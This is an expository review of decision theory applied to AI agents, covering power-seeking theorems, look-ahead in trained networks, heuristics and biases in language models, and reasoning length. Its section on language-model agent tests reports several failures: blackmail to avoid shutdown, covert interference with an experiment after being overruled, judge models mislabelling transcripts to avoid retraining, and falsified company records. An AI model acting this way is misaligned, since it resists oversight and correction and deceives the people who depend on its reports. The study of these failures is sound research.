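Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found one by counting. Suppose the coding agent can shut down now, which leaves one final outcome, or continue, which leaves three: a working fix, an honest failure report or a special-cased test. Give each of the four outcomes a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

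$$P(\text{continuing is best}) = \frac{3}{1+3} = \frac{3}{4}$$

The shape of the distribution makes no difference, and the rewards don't even need to be random. The fixed rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of these, and continuing is best in the other 18. In the theorems, "most reward functions" likewise means most rearrangements of a given reward function.

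Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy for reward function $R$ collects from $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays in whichever outcome it reaches, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and continuing has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

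The theorems extend this to much larger environments, for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, death leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leads to thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, though few resemble the game's real score. An agent that maximizes only the reward at its next step has no such tendency, since shutting down and continuing each lead to one next state.

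### What the counting assumes

The theorems assume that the environment is finite and that the agent observes it fully and acts optimally in it. They also give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Developers don't pick rewards this way, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. A trained network may not satisfy the other assumptions either. It is rarely optimal, and it may not have learned to pursue its reward function at all.

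Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that agents can tend to seek power without being optimal, as long as the process producing their behavior is retargetable. This roughly means that whenever the process leads to the smaller set of outcomes, swapping some rewards would redirect it to the larger set. Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which rewards are rare. The older learning algorithm DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have redirected it elsewhere. Algorithms that explore better can be redirected, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that power-seeking tendencies will grow as training methods improve.

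An example in the same paper shows how much depends on whether rewards are attached to final outcomes or to actions. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder, which is one of five first actions. If the rearranged rewards are assigned to final outcomes, most arrangements make the player climb down, because survival leads to far more outcomes. If they are assigned to the five actions, the player does something else in four arrangements out of five, and dies. The counting is equally valid in both cases, so the prediction comes from the assumption that the agent cares about distant outcomes and not about its own actions.

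The prediction that agents will seek power has gaps even for agents that care about outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that there is something right about instrumental convergence, but proves that any notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal leaves some pairs of options unranked. It therefore can't predict which of those options an agent will choose. The paper argues that the instrumental convergence thesis is more useful for agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

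### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to include training in the argument in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

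Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks one goal at random from this set, then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down. It can collect the shutdown reward only once but can revisit some other states repeatedly. Suppose a goal assigns 10 to shutdown and 1 to such a state, and the repeated visits count as 4 visits after discounting. Shutting down is then worth 10 and continuing is worth 4. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and continuing is worth 40. If the agent can reach $n$ states of this kind, every goal that favors shutdown has $n$ distinct counterparts that favor continuing, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favor continuing, which is again three quarters when there are three such states.

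The swaps have to leave the agent's training behavior optimal. To guarantee this, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Training then puts no constraint on the rewards of the states the agent can still reach, so the theorem again relies on counting unconstrained rewards. A coding agent that receives a shutdown notice is in a more familiar situation than this, because it has seen many instructions to stop.

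Turner, the first author of the original theorems, rejected the premise that training picks a random compatible goal. Most compatible goals are bizarre. For example, if the cheese was always near the top right of a maze in training, a goal that rewards only the bottom-left square of new mazes fits the training perfectly. Turner had studied a maze-solving network that behaved nothing like an agent with a typical compatible goal, and he had predicted its behavior fairly well beforehand by asking what training had reinforced. He still expected capable agents to show instrumental convergence, but he thought the theorem gave no valid argument for it, and said he regretted the time he had spent on the power-seeking work.

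Krakovna answered that the goal set was meant to predict only power-seeking, not behavior in general, and that an agent pursuing different compatible goals in different situations would still tend to avoid shutdown. Another participant pointed out that the network doesn't need to represent a reward function, as long as it acts consistently with one. Turner replied that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact.

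Turner seems right about the evidence. Giving every compatible goal equal weight assumes something about how networks generalize, and under that assumption, what the maze network did was very unlikely. Krakovna's narrower claim could still be true if most of the goals that training produces are easier to achieve if the agent stays on, but that is an empirical claim, which the theorem can't establish.

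### Do trained networks look ahead?

To avoid shutdown for the sake of a goal, an agent has to foresee that shutdown would stop it from achieving that goal. The strongest evidence that trained networks can look ahead like this comes from games.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They ran it without the engine's search program, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, recorded the network's activity on it, and copied the activity for one square into a run on the original position. At one layer, doing this for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct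 first move by an average of 1.88, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The average reduction for the most influential unrelated square was 0.55. A simple probe also identified the player's best second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

The network can look ahead without acting on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the moves that the same network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the correct move but the final output was a different one. The look-ahead signals were still present in these puzzles, and 45.6% of the winning lines ended in checkmate. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

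Most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from concepts linked to safe play, it recovered 71.7% of the solutions. The network had found these moves but played others because of a learned preference for caution. An observer who assumed that it was maximizing its chance of winning would have to conclude, wrongly, that it had missed them.

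In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban agent with no built-in model of the game. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and lets them influence its actions. Probes of the network's activity predicted which way the agent would later push a box off each square far better than probes given only the board. The predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the agent abandoned a blocked route and formed a longer one. The researchers could also change the agent's actions by changing the plan inside the network.

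*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network stores future moves in 59 of its 96 internal channels, each of which works like a map of the board. Its weights extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, while negative values at obstacles erase routes that don't work. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

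Sokoban is nearly impossible without planning, so training would be expected to produce it. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) looked for planning in a task where agents could survive without it. Their agents searched a 96-by-96 grid for patches of food that run out and slowly refill, while avoiding predators. A decoder trained on the network's memory accurately predicted an agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. The agents also returned more often to patches they had visited recently or that had yielded a lot of food. The researchers call this implicit planning, but note that it is hard to distinguish from a simple rule for heading to food by behavior alone. The decoder result is not conclusive either, because the future position of an agent following a habitual route is also predictable. An intervention like those in Sokoban would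 provide stronger evidence.

The evidence for language models is more mixed. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In one experiment, the models listed 60 guesses of people's heights from each of 69 starting values. The models' internal activity predicted the next few guesses much better than distant ones. As a model made more guesses, its activity explained more of the variation in the guess about three places ahead, rising to nearly 80% for Llama and close to 100% for Qwen. Part of this rise may reflect repetition rather than planning, because the models always produced their most probable token, which can make such lists repetitive.

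In the other experiment, the models were given 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the list. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.91, and later numbers drifted towards 10. When the researchers restarted Llama from 64 numbers it had produced, its first number averaged 9.39. Yan and colleagues explain this by proposing that human-written text is slightly foreign to a model, so the model begins from its general expectations and follows the request better once it has written more. The data only partly support this. Starting from its own numbers brought Llama's first number reliably closer to the true mean at three of the seven means tested and took it further away at two. For Qwen, it made no reliable difference at any of them.

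A poor first action matters most for an agent whose early actions are hard to undo. But these models answered immediately, while many current agents write pages of reasoning before acting. If Yan and colleagues are right, that reasoning should improve the first action, which would be easy to test.

### Tests on language-model agents

Simulated workplaces test instrumental goals more directly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall their earlier finding that models from several companies would, in some scenarios, blackmail a user to avoid shutdown. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in removing this behavior from its models in the original tests.

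A model may resist shutdown for simpler reasons than Omohundro's chess robot would, although the blackmail resembles the robot's behavior. If the model is instructed both to finish a task and to accept shutdown, with neither given priority, it may just be following the instruction to finish the task. A clear statement that shutdown comes first should then end the resistance. An agent protecting a goal would still have the same reason to resist after that statement, and should resist less only when shutdown no longer threatens the goal.

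The 2026 simulations cover other failures. In one, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory is working on an experiment. It has objected to the experiment out of concern for the welfare of AI models, and the project lead has overruled it. Lynch and colleagues ran this simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly, but each interfered openly in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

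These agents acted against instructions because they objected to an outcome, which is worrying in itself. It isn't evidence of instrumental convergence, because they gained no resources and did nothing to keep themselves running. The simulated records also showed an agent that had objected twice, so a model that continues the character it finds in its prompt might have done the same. We also can't be sure the models believed the situation was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, although it interfered covertly about as often in those runs (7 of 12) as in the rest (4 of 8).

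A second set of experiments comes closer to testing the drive to protect one's goals. Models had to label 18 transcripts as "compliant" or "non-compliant". In every transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that transcripts labeled "non-compliant" would be used to train such behavior out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. Its error rate was 16.7% when the prompt attached that consequence to the "compliant" label instead, and 27.8% when the prompt stated no consequence. For Claude Opus 4.8, moving the consequence to the "compliant" label reduced the error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%.

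Ambiguous instructions explain part of this. The judges had to say whether the model followed its operator's instructions, and some reasoned that a refusal complied with higher-level rules. A stricter definition reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, although it then gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose one. But the original wording was equally ambiguous whichever label carried the consequence, so ambiguity can't explain why the error rate depended on the consequence. Most likely, the loose wording left room for a wrong answer, and the judges gave one to avoid the consequence of the right answer. Some judges still gave the wrong label when the prompt explicitly allowed them to abstain, including Opus 4.8 in 16.7% of calls.

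If almost any goal led to such behavior, models from different companies should show it at broadly similar rates. With the original wording and the consequence attached to the correct label, four judge models from other companies gave the wrong label in only 1.1% to 14.4% of calls. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models often defend. Still, the results fit models acting on particular values learned in training better than they fit a drive common to all goals. Some failures in the simulations came from too much obedience instead. In a scenario about a founder hiding a suspicious payment, DeepSeek V4 altered company records to help the user in all 20 runs.

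## Satisficing, heuristics and biases

In its simplest form, expected utility theory assumes that an agent compares all its options. A coding agent can't compare every possible repair, so it needs rules for when to stop looking and which information to ignore. Psychologists have proposed several such rules to describe how people decide, and researchers now test them on language models.

### Three rules for choosing

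In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected to the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows nearly everything relevant and can calculate which option is best. Simon's agent has an aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. It looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. If the level is 70 and the options are worth 55, 72 and 90, in that order, the agent takes the 72 and never sees the 90. A maximizer takes the 90 in any order, so changing the order can show which rule an agent follows. Simon also let the level rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

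*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews more than 60 years of research and concludes that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the agent knows the probabilities, but can be highly effective when it doesn't.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a shortcut called Take The Best for questions such as which of two cities is larger. A person who recognizes only one city picks it. If they recognize both, they first check the most reliable cue, such as whether either city is the national capital. If that cue favors one city, they pick it and stop. Otherwise they check the next most reliable cue, and they guess if no cue separates the cities. The rule never adds cues up, so ten weaker cues pointing to the other city can't change the answer. A coding agent would be using Take The Best if it opened whichever file the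 error message named and ignored its other evidence about where the bug might be.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, still multiplies values by probabilities but distorts both. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not as a level of total wealth. In the theory's 1992 version, with the numbers that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for a typical participant, a change of $x$ dollars has the value $v(x)$ and a probability $p$ gets the weight $w(p)$:

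$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter a little less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain, an effect psychologists call loss aversion. A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5%, while a 50% chance gets only about 42%. Overweighting small chances helps explain why people buy lottery tickets.

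*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the theory with two questions from the 1979 paper. In the first, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for sure and a coin flip for another $1,000. The sure gain has a value of 237 and the gamble 0.421 × 437 ≈ 184, so the theory predicts that the person will take the $500. In the second, a person who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for sure and a coin flip between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. The sure loss has a value of −534 and the gamble −0.454 × 982 ≈ −446, so the theory predicts that the person will gamble. Most people choose this way. But both questions offer a total of $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so no utility function over total wealth can explain why people switch from the sure option to the gamble.

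### Famous questions and ordinary purchases

Bini and colleagues put sixteen classic questions to twelve models from four companies, 100 times each. Six questions were about preferences, like the pair above, and ten were about beliefs, such as those testing whether people take sample size into account. The researchers called an answer human-like if it was irrational in the same way as most human participants' answers.

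On preference questions, newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, and its successor, Claude 3 Opus, to four. On belief questions, newer models instead gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Larger models also gave more rational answers to belief questions than smaller models of the same generation. They gave fewer rational answers to preference questions, but the increase in human-like answers was too small to distinguish from chance. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trends may not extend to current models that reason at length.

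The preference result seems to conflict with *Utility Engineering*, in which larger models' valuations of lotteries were closer to what expected utility theory requires. The conflict may arise because Bini and colleagues used questions that textbooks have reprinted for decades. Textbooks give the correct answers to belief questions but mostly report what people chose on preference questions. A model that remembered more of this text would therefore answer belief questions more rationally and preference questions more as people do. Bini and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they suggest instead that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like.

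Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, wrote new questions instead of using famous ones. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose between a standard and a premium version of products such as a chef's knife. Some prompts suggested pleasure, for example by calling the purchase a treat, and others suggested practicality. They took their predictions from a theory of human choice by economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues. In that theory, context leads a person to categorize a purchase as a luxury or a staple, and the category changes how much weight the person gives to quality and price. Someone who sees jam as a luxury, for example, should care more about quality and less about price.

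The first prediction held for every model. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version after a pleasure cue as after a practical one. The cues also had the most effect on products that were neither clearly luxuries nor clearly staples, as the theory implies. But the weights on quality and price mostly did not change as predicted. In the ten models that allowed this measurement, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both more sensitivity to quality and less to price, close to the 25% expected if each shift had gone up or down at random. Someone who had tested only the models' choices would have concluded that they choose as people do.

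The same data count against a simple version of Take The Best. The premium version always had the better description, so a model that decided on quality alone would have ignored the price. But models chose the premium version 15 percentage points less often when its relative price doubled, and 44 points more often when its relative quality doubled. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, likewise found that a utility model with several features could describe how three larger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose between hotel rooms. It could not describe four smaller models, which tended to pick the first room listed whatever its features. This shortcut is cruder than satisficing, because a satisficer checks whether the first option is good enough.

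### Limited computation or imitation

Many psychologists trace human biases to limited attention and computing power, and some argue that shortcuts are the best use of limited effort. Language models could be biased for the same reason. But they also learned from text in which people show these biases and psychologists describe them, so they could instead be imitating that text.

If a bias comes from limited computation, it should shrink when models get larger or reason for longer, and it should be worst on hard problems. If it comes from imitation, it should match how the training text describes people, even if the text describes them as having the opposite bias, and extra computation may not remove it.

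Sun and colleagues tested the first of these predictions and found little support. The two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to the cues than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Letting the Qwen models reason first never reliably reduced the effect, and increased it in two of the four. The prediction's failure doesn't establish imitation, though. A user who mentions a treat may well want the nicer jam, so a model that has learned to infer what users want would also respond to the cue, and a more capable one might respond more.

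In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested imitation directly with two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that the two were worth the same but that people preferred one, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a coin flip that paid 10 of one or 10 of the other. The models took the sure payment more often when it was in the preferred currency, by 37.5 percentage points when the payment was 10 and by 17 points when it was 5, half the gamble's average value.

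People might have had an unstated reason to prefer Tenits, so a second experiment removed that possibility. The prompt now said that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two were worth the same. The models favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always treated these choices as evidence that people liked Tenits more. Limited computation probably doesn't explain this, since the model only had to notice that 12 is more than 11.

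The third experiment described made-up research on coin flips in which a person could win $6 or lose a smaller or larger amount. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured loss aversion by comparing the gain with the losses a model would risk. A model that accepted a possible loss of $4 but refused $5 would score about 1.35, and a score of 1 means that losses and gains count equally. Qwen scored 1.74 when the prompt described people as loss averse and about 0.94 when it described them as seeking gains. A made-up study of 43 people had the same influence as one of 10,583. GPT-4o's scores shifted in the same direction, but less.

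Finally, the models received real scientific papers that call loss aversion a bias. GPT-4o scored 1.79 after the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion and 1.04 after one that reported hardly any. The prompt's instruction to answer using only the information provided weakens this evidence, because a model that acted on the paper's numbers may have been following that instruction.

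All four experiments also put the human behavior in the prompt, so they don't show that models pick up biases from their training text. One result even suggests that they don't. GPT-4o readily imitated a report in its prompt, but without one it showed little bias, scoring only 1.09, although its training text must have contained many reports that losses count about twice as much as gains.

A result from Bini and colleagues is also consistent with models imitating the prompt. When they gave models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload, an explanation based on limited computation. But instructions for calculating expected utility did not make answers worse, though they did not help either, which suggests that the summary's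 content mattered as well as its length.

Imitation of the prompt therefore has good support in older models, but the errors on belief questions fit limited computation better because they became rarer as models improved. For current models, the imitation account predicts that a reasoning model will still favor Tenits after reading that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, while the limited-computation account predicts that it won't.

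### Settling too early

Bandit problems test whether an agent searches long enough. The agent faces several buttons with unknown average payoffs and has a fixed number of presses. A greedy agent always presses the button that has paid best so far, and may never find a better one. A standard algorithm called upper confidence bound, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty and presses the button with the highest total:

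$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_a$ is the average payoff of button $a$, $n_a$ is how often the agent has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. Suppose that after 20 presses, one button has averaged 0.6 over 15 presses and another 0.5 over 5. Their UCB scores are 1.23 and 1.59, so a UCB agent presses the second button next, while a greedy agent presses the first.

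*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on such problems. With ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tried four buttons on average, and the two larger models tried 6.5. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its history, even when that action earned low rewards. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, mostly avoided this but remained greedy.

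Schmied and colleagues then told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the totals and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. They call this the knowing–doing gap, and it is a reason not to infer an agent's beliefs from its actions alone.

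Reinforcement learning reduced the greediness but did not eliminate it. Training on the payoffs raised the share of buttons the smallest model tried by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for untried buttons raised that share from about 50% to 70%. Training the model to imitate UCB worked better and brought its results close to the algorithm's own, even without written reasoning. A network of this size can therefore explore well, and its greediness came largely from what it had learned. Computation also mattered, since doubling the space for reasoning during reinforcement learning improved the model's results.

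Newer models still have trouble exploring, but greedy choice isn't always the cause. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and two older models repeatedly handed arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. The models usually committed to one helper within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that giving options informative names reduced exploration, which helped when the names matched the payoffs but severely hurt performance when they didn't.

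*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. People and models sampled four buttons, one of which showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and then named the odd one. Extended reasoning cut the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but those from bad sampling by only 3.0. Every model sampled worse than people did. The best strategy in this game is to keep sampling the button that currently looks most likely to be the odd one, so greedy sampling can't explain why the models did worse. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose its samples almost regardless of the evidence.

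In Karim and Keon's *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), models had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of many simulated proteins. On the main test, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% of their measurements to re-test candidates, while two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often relied on a single lucky measurement. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest to the scripts, at 44%, but all five models picked a worse protein than either script did. The three models that re-tested most did so less when given a list of untried candidates, so their re-testing was partly due to trouble coming up with new ones. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the results may understate their ability.

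Some newer models do search thoroughly when the task is simple. In *CheeseBench* (2026), which adapts laboratory tests for rodents, Claude Opus 4.7 solved every trial of a maze that requires the model to remember which arms it has visited. The best open model solved 10% of the trials.

Even the strongest models still fail at most harder searches. In *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), five models controlled a simulated robot in kitchens where the information they needed was hidden, for example inside a closed cabinet. GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks, 23%. In the three best models, 43% to 46% of failures occurred because the agent never gathered the evidence it needed, and only 18% to 21% because it moved clumsily. The agent had usually seen the unopened cabinet or box several times. Models also differed in how well they learned from trial and error. When a cover hid the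 bolts on a puzzle box, GPT-6 Astra still opened it 96% of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 94% to 37%. In about half of its failures, Claude Opus 5.5 pulled the same blocked bolt at least three times.

Simon's satisficing agent stops when an option reaches its aspiration level. Here the task set the level, and GPT-6 Astra usually stopped before reaching it. It submitted its work in almost every episode, but only 27% of those submissions were complete. These early stops could still be satisficing if the model's own aspiration level was lower than the task's, but nobody had measured that level beforehand.

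## Resource-rational analysis and how long a model thinks

A satisficing agent stops at its aspiration level, but Simon's theory gives no general rule for how high that level should be. Resource-rational analysis derives the stopping point by comparing what more thought would gain with the time and computation it would use. If the analysis holds for language models, an observer who knows both can predict how long a model will reason before answering.

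### From the best action to the best program

The idea grew out of a problem in AI design. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that computing the best action takes time, so no agent can always act perfectly in a realistic environment. A chess program that searched every line of play would lose on time long before it found the right move. Choosing the best computations for each decision doesn't solve the problem, because that choice also takes computation and is often harder than the original decision.

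Their solution is to look for the best program instead of the best action. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run and $V$ is the expected utility of running program $l$ on that machine in the environments $\mathbf{E}$. Unlike perfect rationality, this is a standard that some program always meets.

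In a simple case, an agent has several decision procedures, each with a quality $q$ and a running time $t$, and each unit of time lowers the value of the result by $c$. Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program runs the single procedure with the highest $q - ct$. Suppose the coding agent can guess from the error message (quality 0.4, one minute), read the relevant file (0.7, five minutes) or trace the whole program (0.8, 20 minutes). If $c$ is 0.01 per minute, the three options are worth 0.39, 0.65 and 0.60, so the agent should read the file. It should guess if $c$ is 0.1, and trace the program if $c$ is 0.

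Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this design standard into a method for explaining human thought. They propose that a person in situation $s$ uses the mental strategy $h$, out of those the brain can carry out, that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid s, h\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(h) \mid s\big]$$

The penalty for thinking includes whatever else the same time and attention could have achieved. People don't have to solve this equation in their heads, because evolution, development and learning have mostly solved it for them. For a language model, training would have to solve it.

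The method has five stages. A researcher first defines the problem and its ideal solution, then lists the available mental operations and the resources each one uses. Next, the researcher derives the strategy that best balances accuracy against resource use and compares its predictions with data. If they don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem or resources and starts again, or stops if the assumptions are already realistic. The theory can therefore turn out to be wrong, as in simple perceptual judgments, where people gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy requires.

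### When another step is worth taking

The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberation, as Oh and Gobet (2025) explain in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 and each step of reasoning costs 0.5. If the next step would raise the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 80%, its expected gain is 10 × 0.10 = 1 and its value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent takes it. If another step would raise the chance only to 84%, its value is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the agent stops with a 20% chance of being wrong.

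An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too soon. If a third step would raise the chance from 84% to 95%, the last two steps would together gain 1.5 and cost 1, so the agent should take both.

A simple model connects thinking time to difficulty. Suppose the chance of success after $n$ steps is $1 - e^{-n/d}$, where a larger $d$ means a harder problem. With a prize $V$ and a cost $c$ per step, thinking stops being worthwhile when the gain from a little more of it, $(V/d)\,e^{-n/d}$, falls to $c$. The best number of steps is therefore

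$$n^* = d \,\ln\frac{V}{c\,d}$$

or zero if that is negative. With the prize and cost above, this gives 4.6 steps for $d = 2$, 7.3 for $d = 7$, 4.3 for $d = 15$ and none from $d = 20$ upwards. An agent should think longer as problems get harder, but only up to a point, and should not even start on hopeless ones.

Resource-rational analysis predicts that models that reason in writing will write more on harder problems as long as the extra reasoning helps, switch from the simplest method when a problem grows too large for it, and stop when more reasoning can't improve the answer.

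### Longer reasoning on harder problems

Reasoning models tend to write more on problems that take people longer. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with human response times on the same problems. According to a summary in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), the correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across tasks, although the second figure rests on only seven tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a similar link in choices between competing explanations, even after correcting for item length. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general correspondence between the number of tokens models used and the effort people needed.

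Hu and Wang's own experiment makes it hard to attribute the link to general wordiness. They gave two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, easier and harder versions of arithmetic problems, such as adding two numbers or three. The models reasoned longer on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people down when the problem was written in numerals but not when it was written in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same difference.

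None of this shows that the models trade off accuracy against effort, because harder problems often contain more steps. A program that wrote out long multiplication in full would also write more for larger numbers, without making any such trade-off.

A model's familiarity with a problem could also affect how long it thinks. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on written records of the A\* search algorithm solving mazes. The number of operations A\* needs to solve a maze exactly measures the maze's difficulty. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of the networks' written search was only loosely related to that number, and the few cases with a clear relation were close to the training mazes. The researchers conclude that the networks were approximately recalling familiar searches rather than adapting to difficulty. Large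 reasoning models learn differently, so this result suggests that the same could be true of them but doesn't show it.

Whether a model stops reasoning when more reasoning can't help is a better test, and models often fail it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models tend to reason too long on simple problems and too little on complex ones. Some ignore instructions to answer directly, or discard a correct answer they were given and start reasoning again. However long it reasoned, the model in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) always multiplied small numbers correctly and almost always failed on very large ones, so longer reasoning was wasted on both.

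Too much reasoning may even reduce accuracy. On several competition problems in the same study, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning, peaked and then fell. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) found that harder questions need more reasoning, but that among attempts at the same question, shorter ones do better. Cutting an attempt short wouldn't necessarily improve it, because the extra length may come from the model trying to recover from a mistake it has already made.

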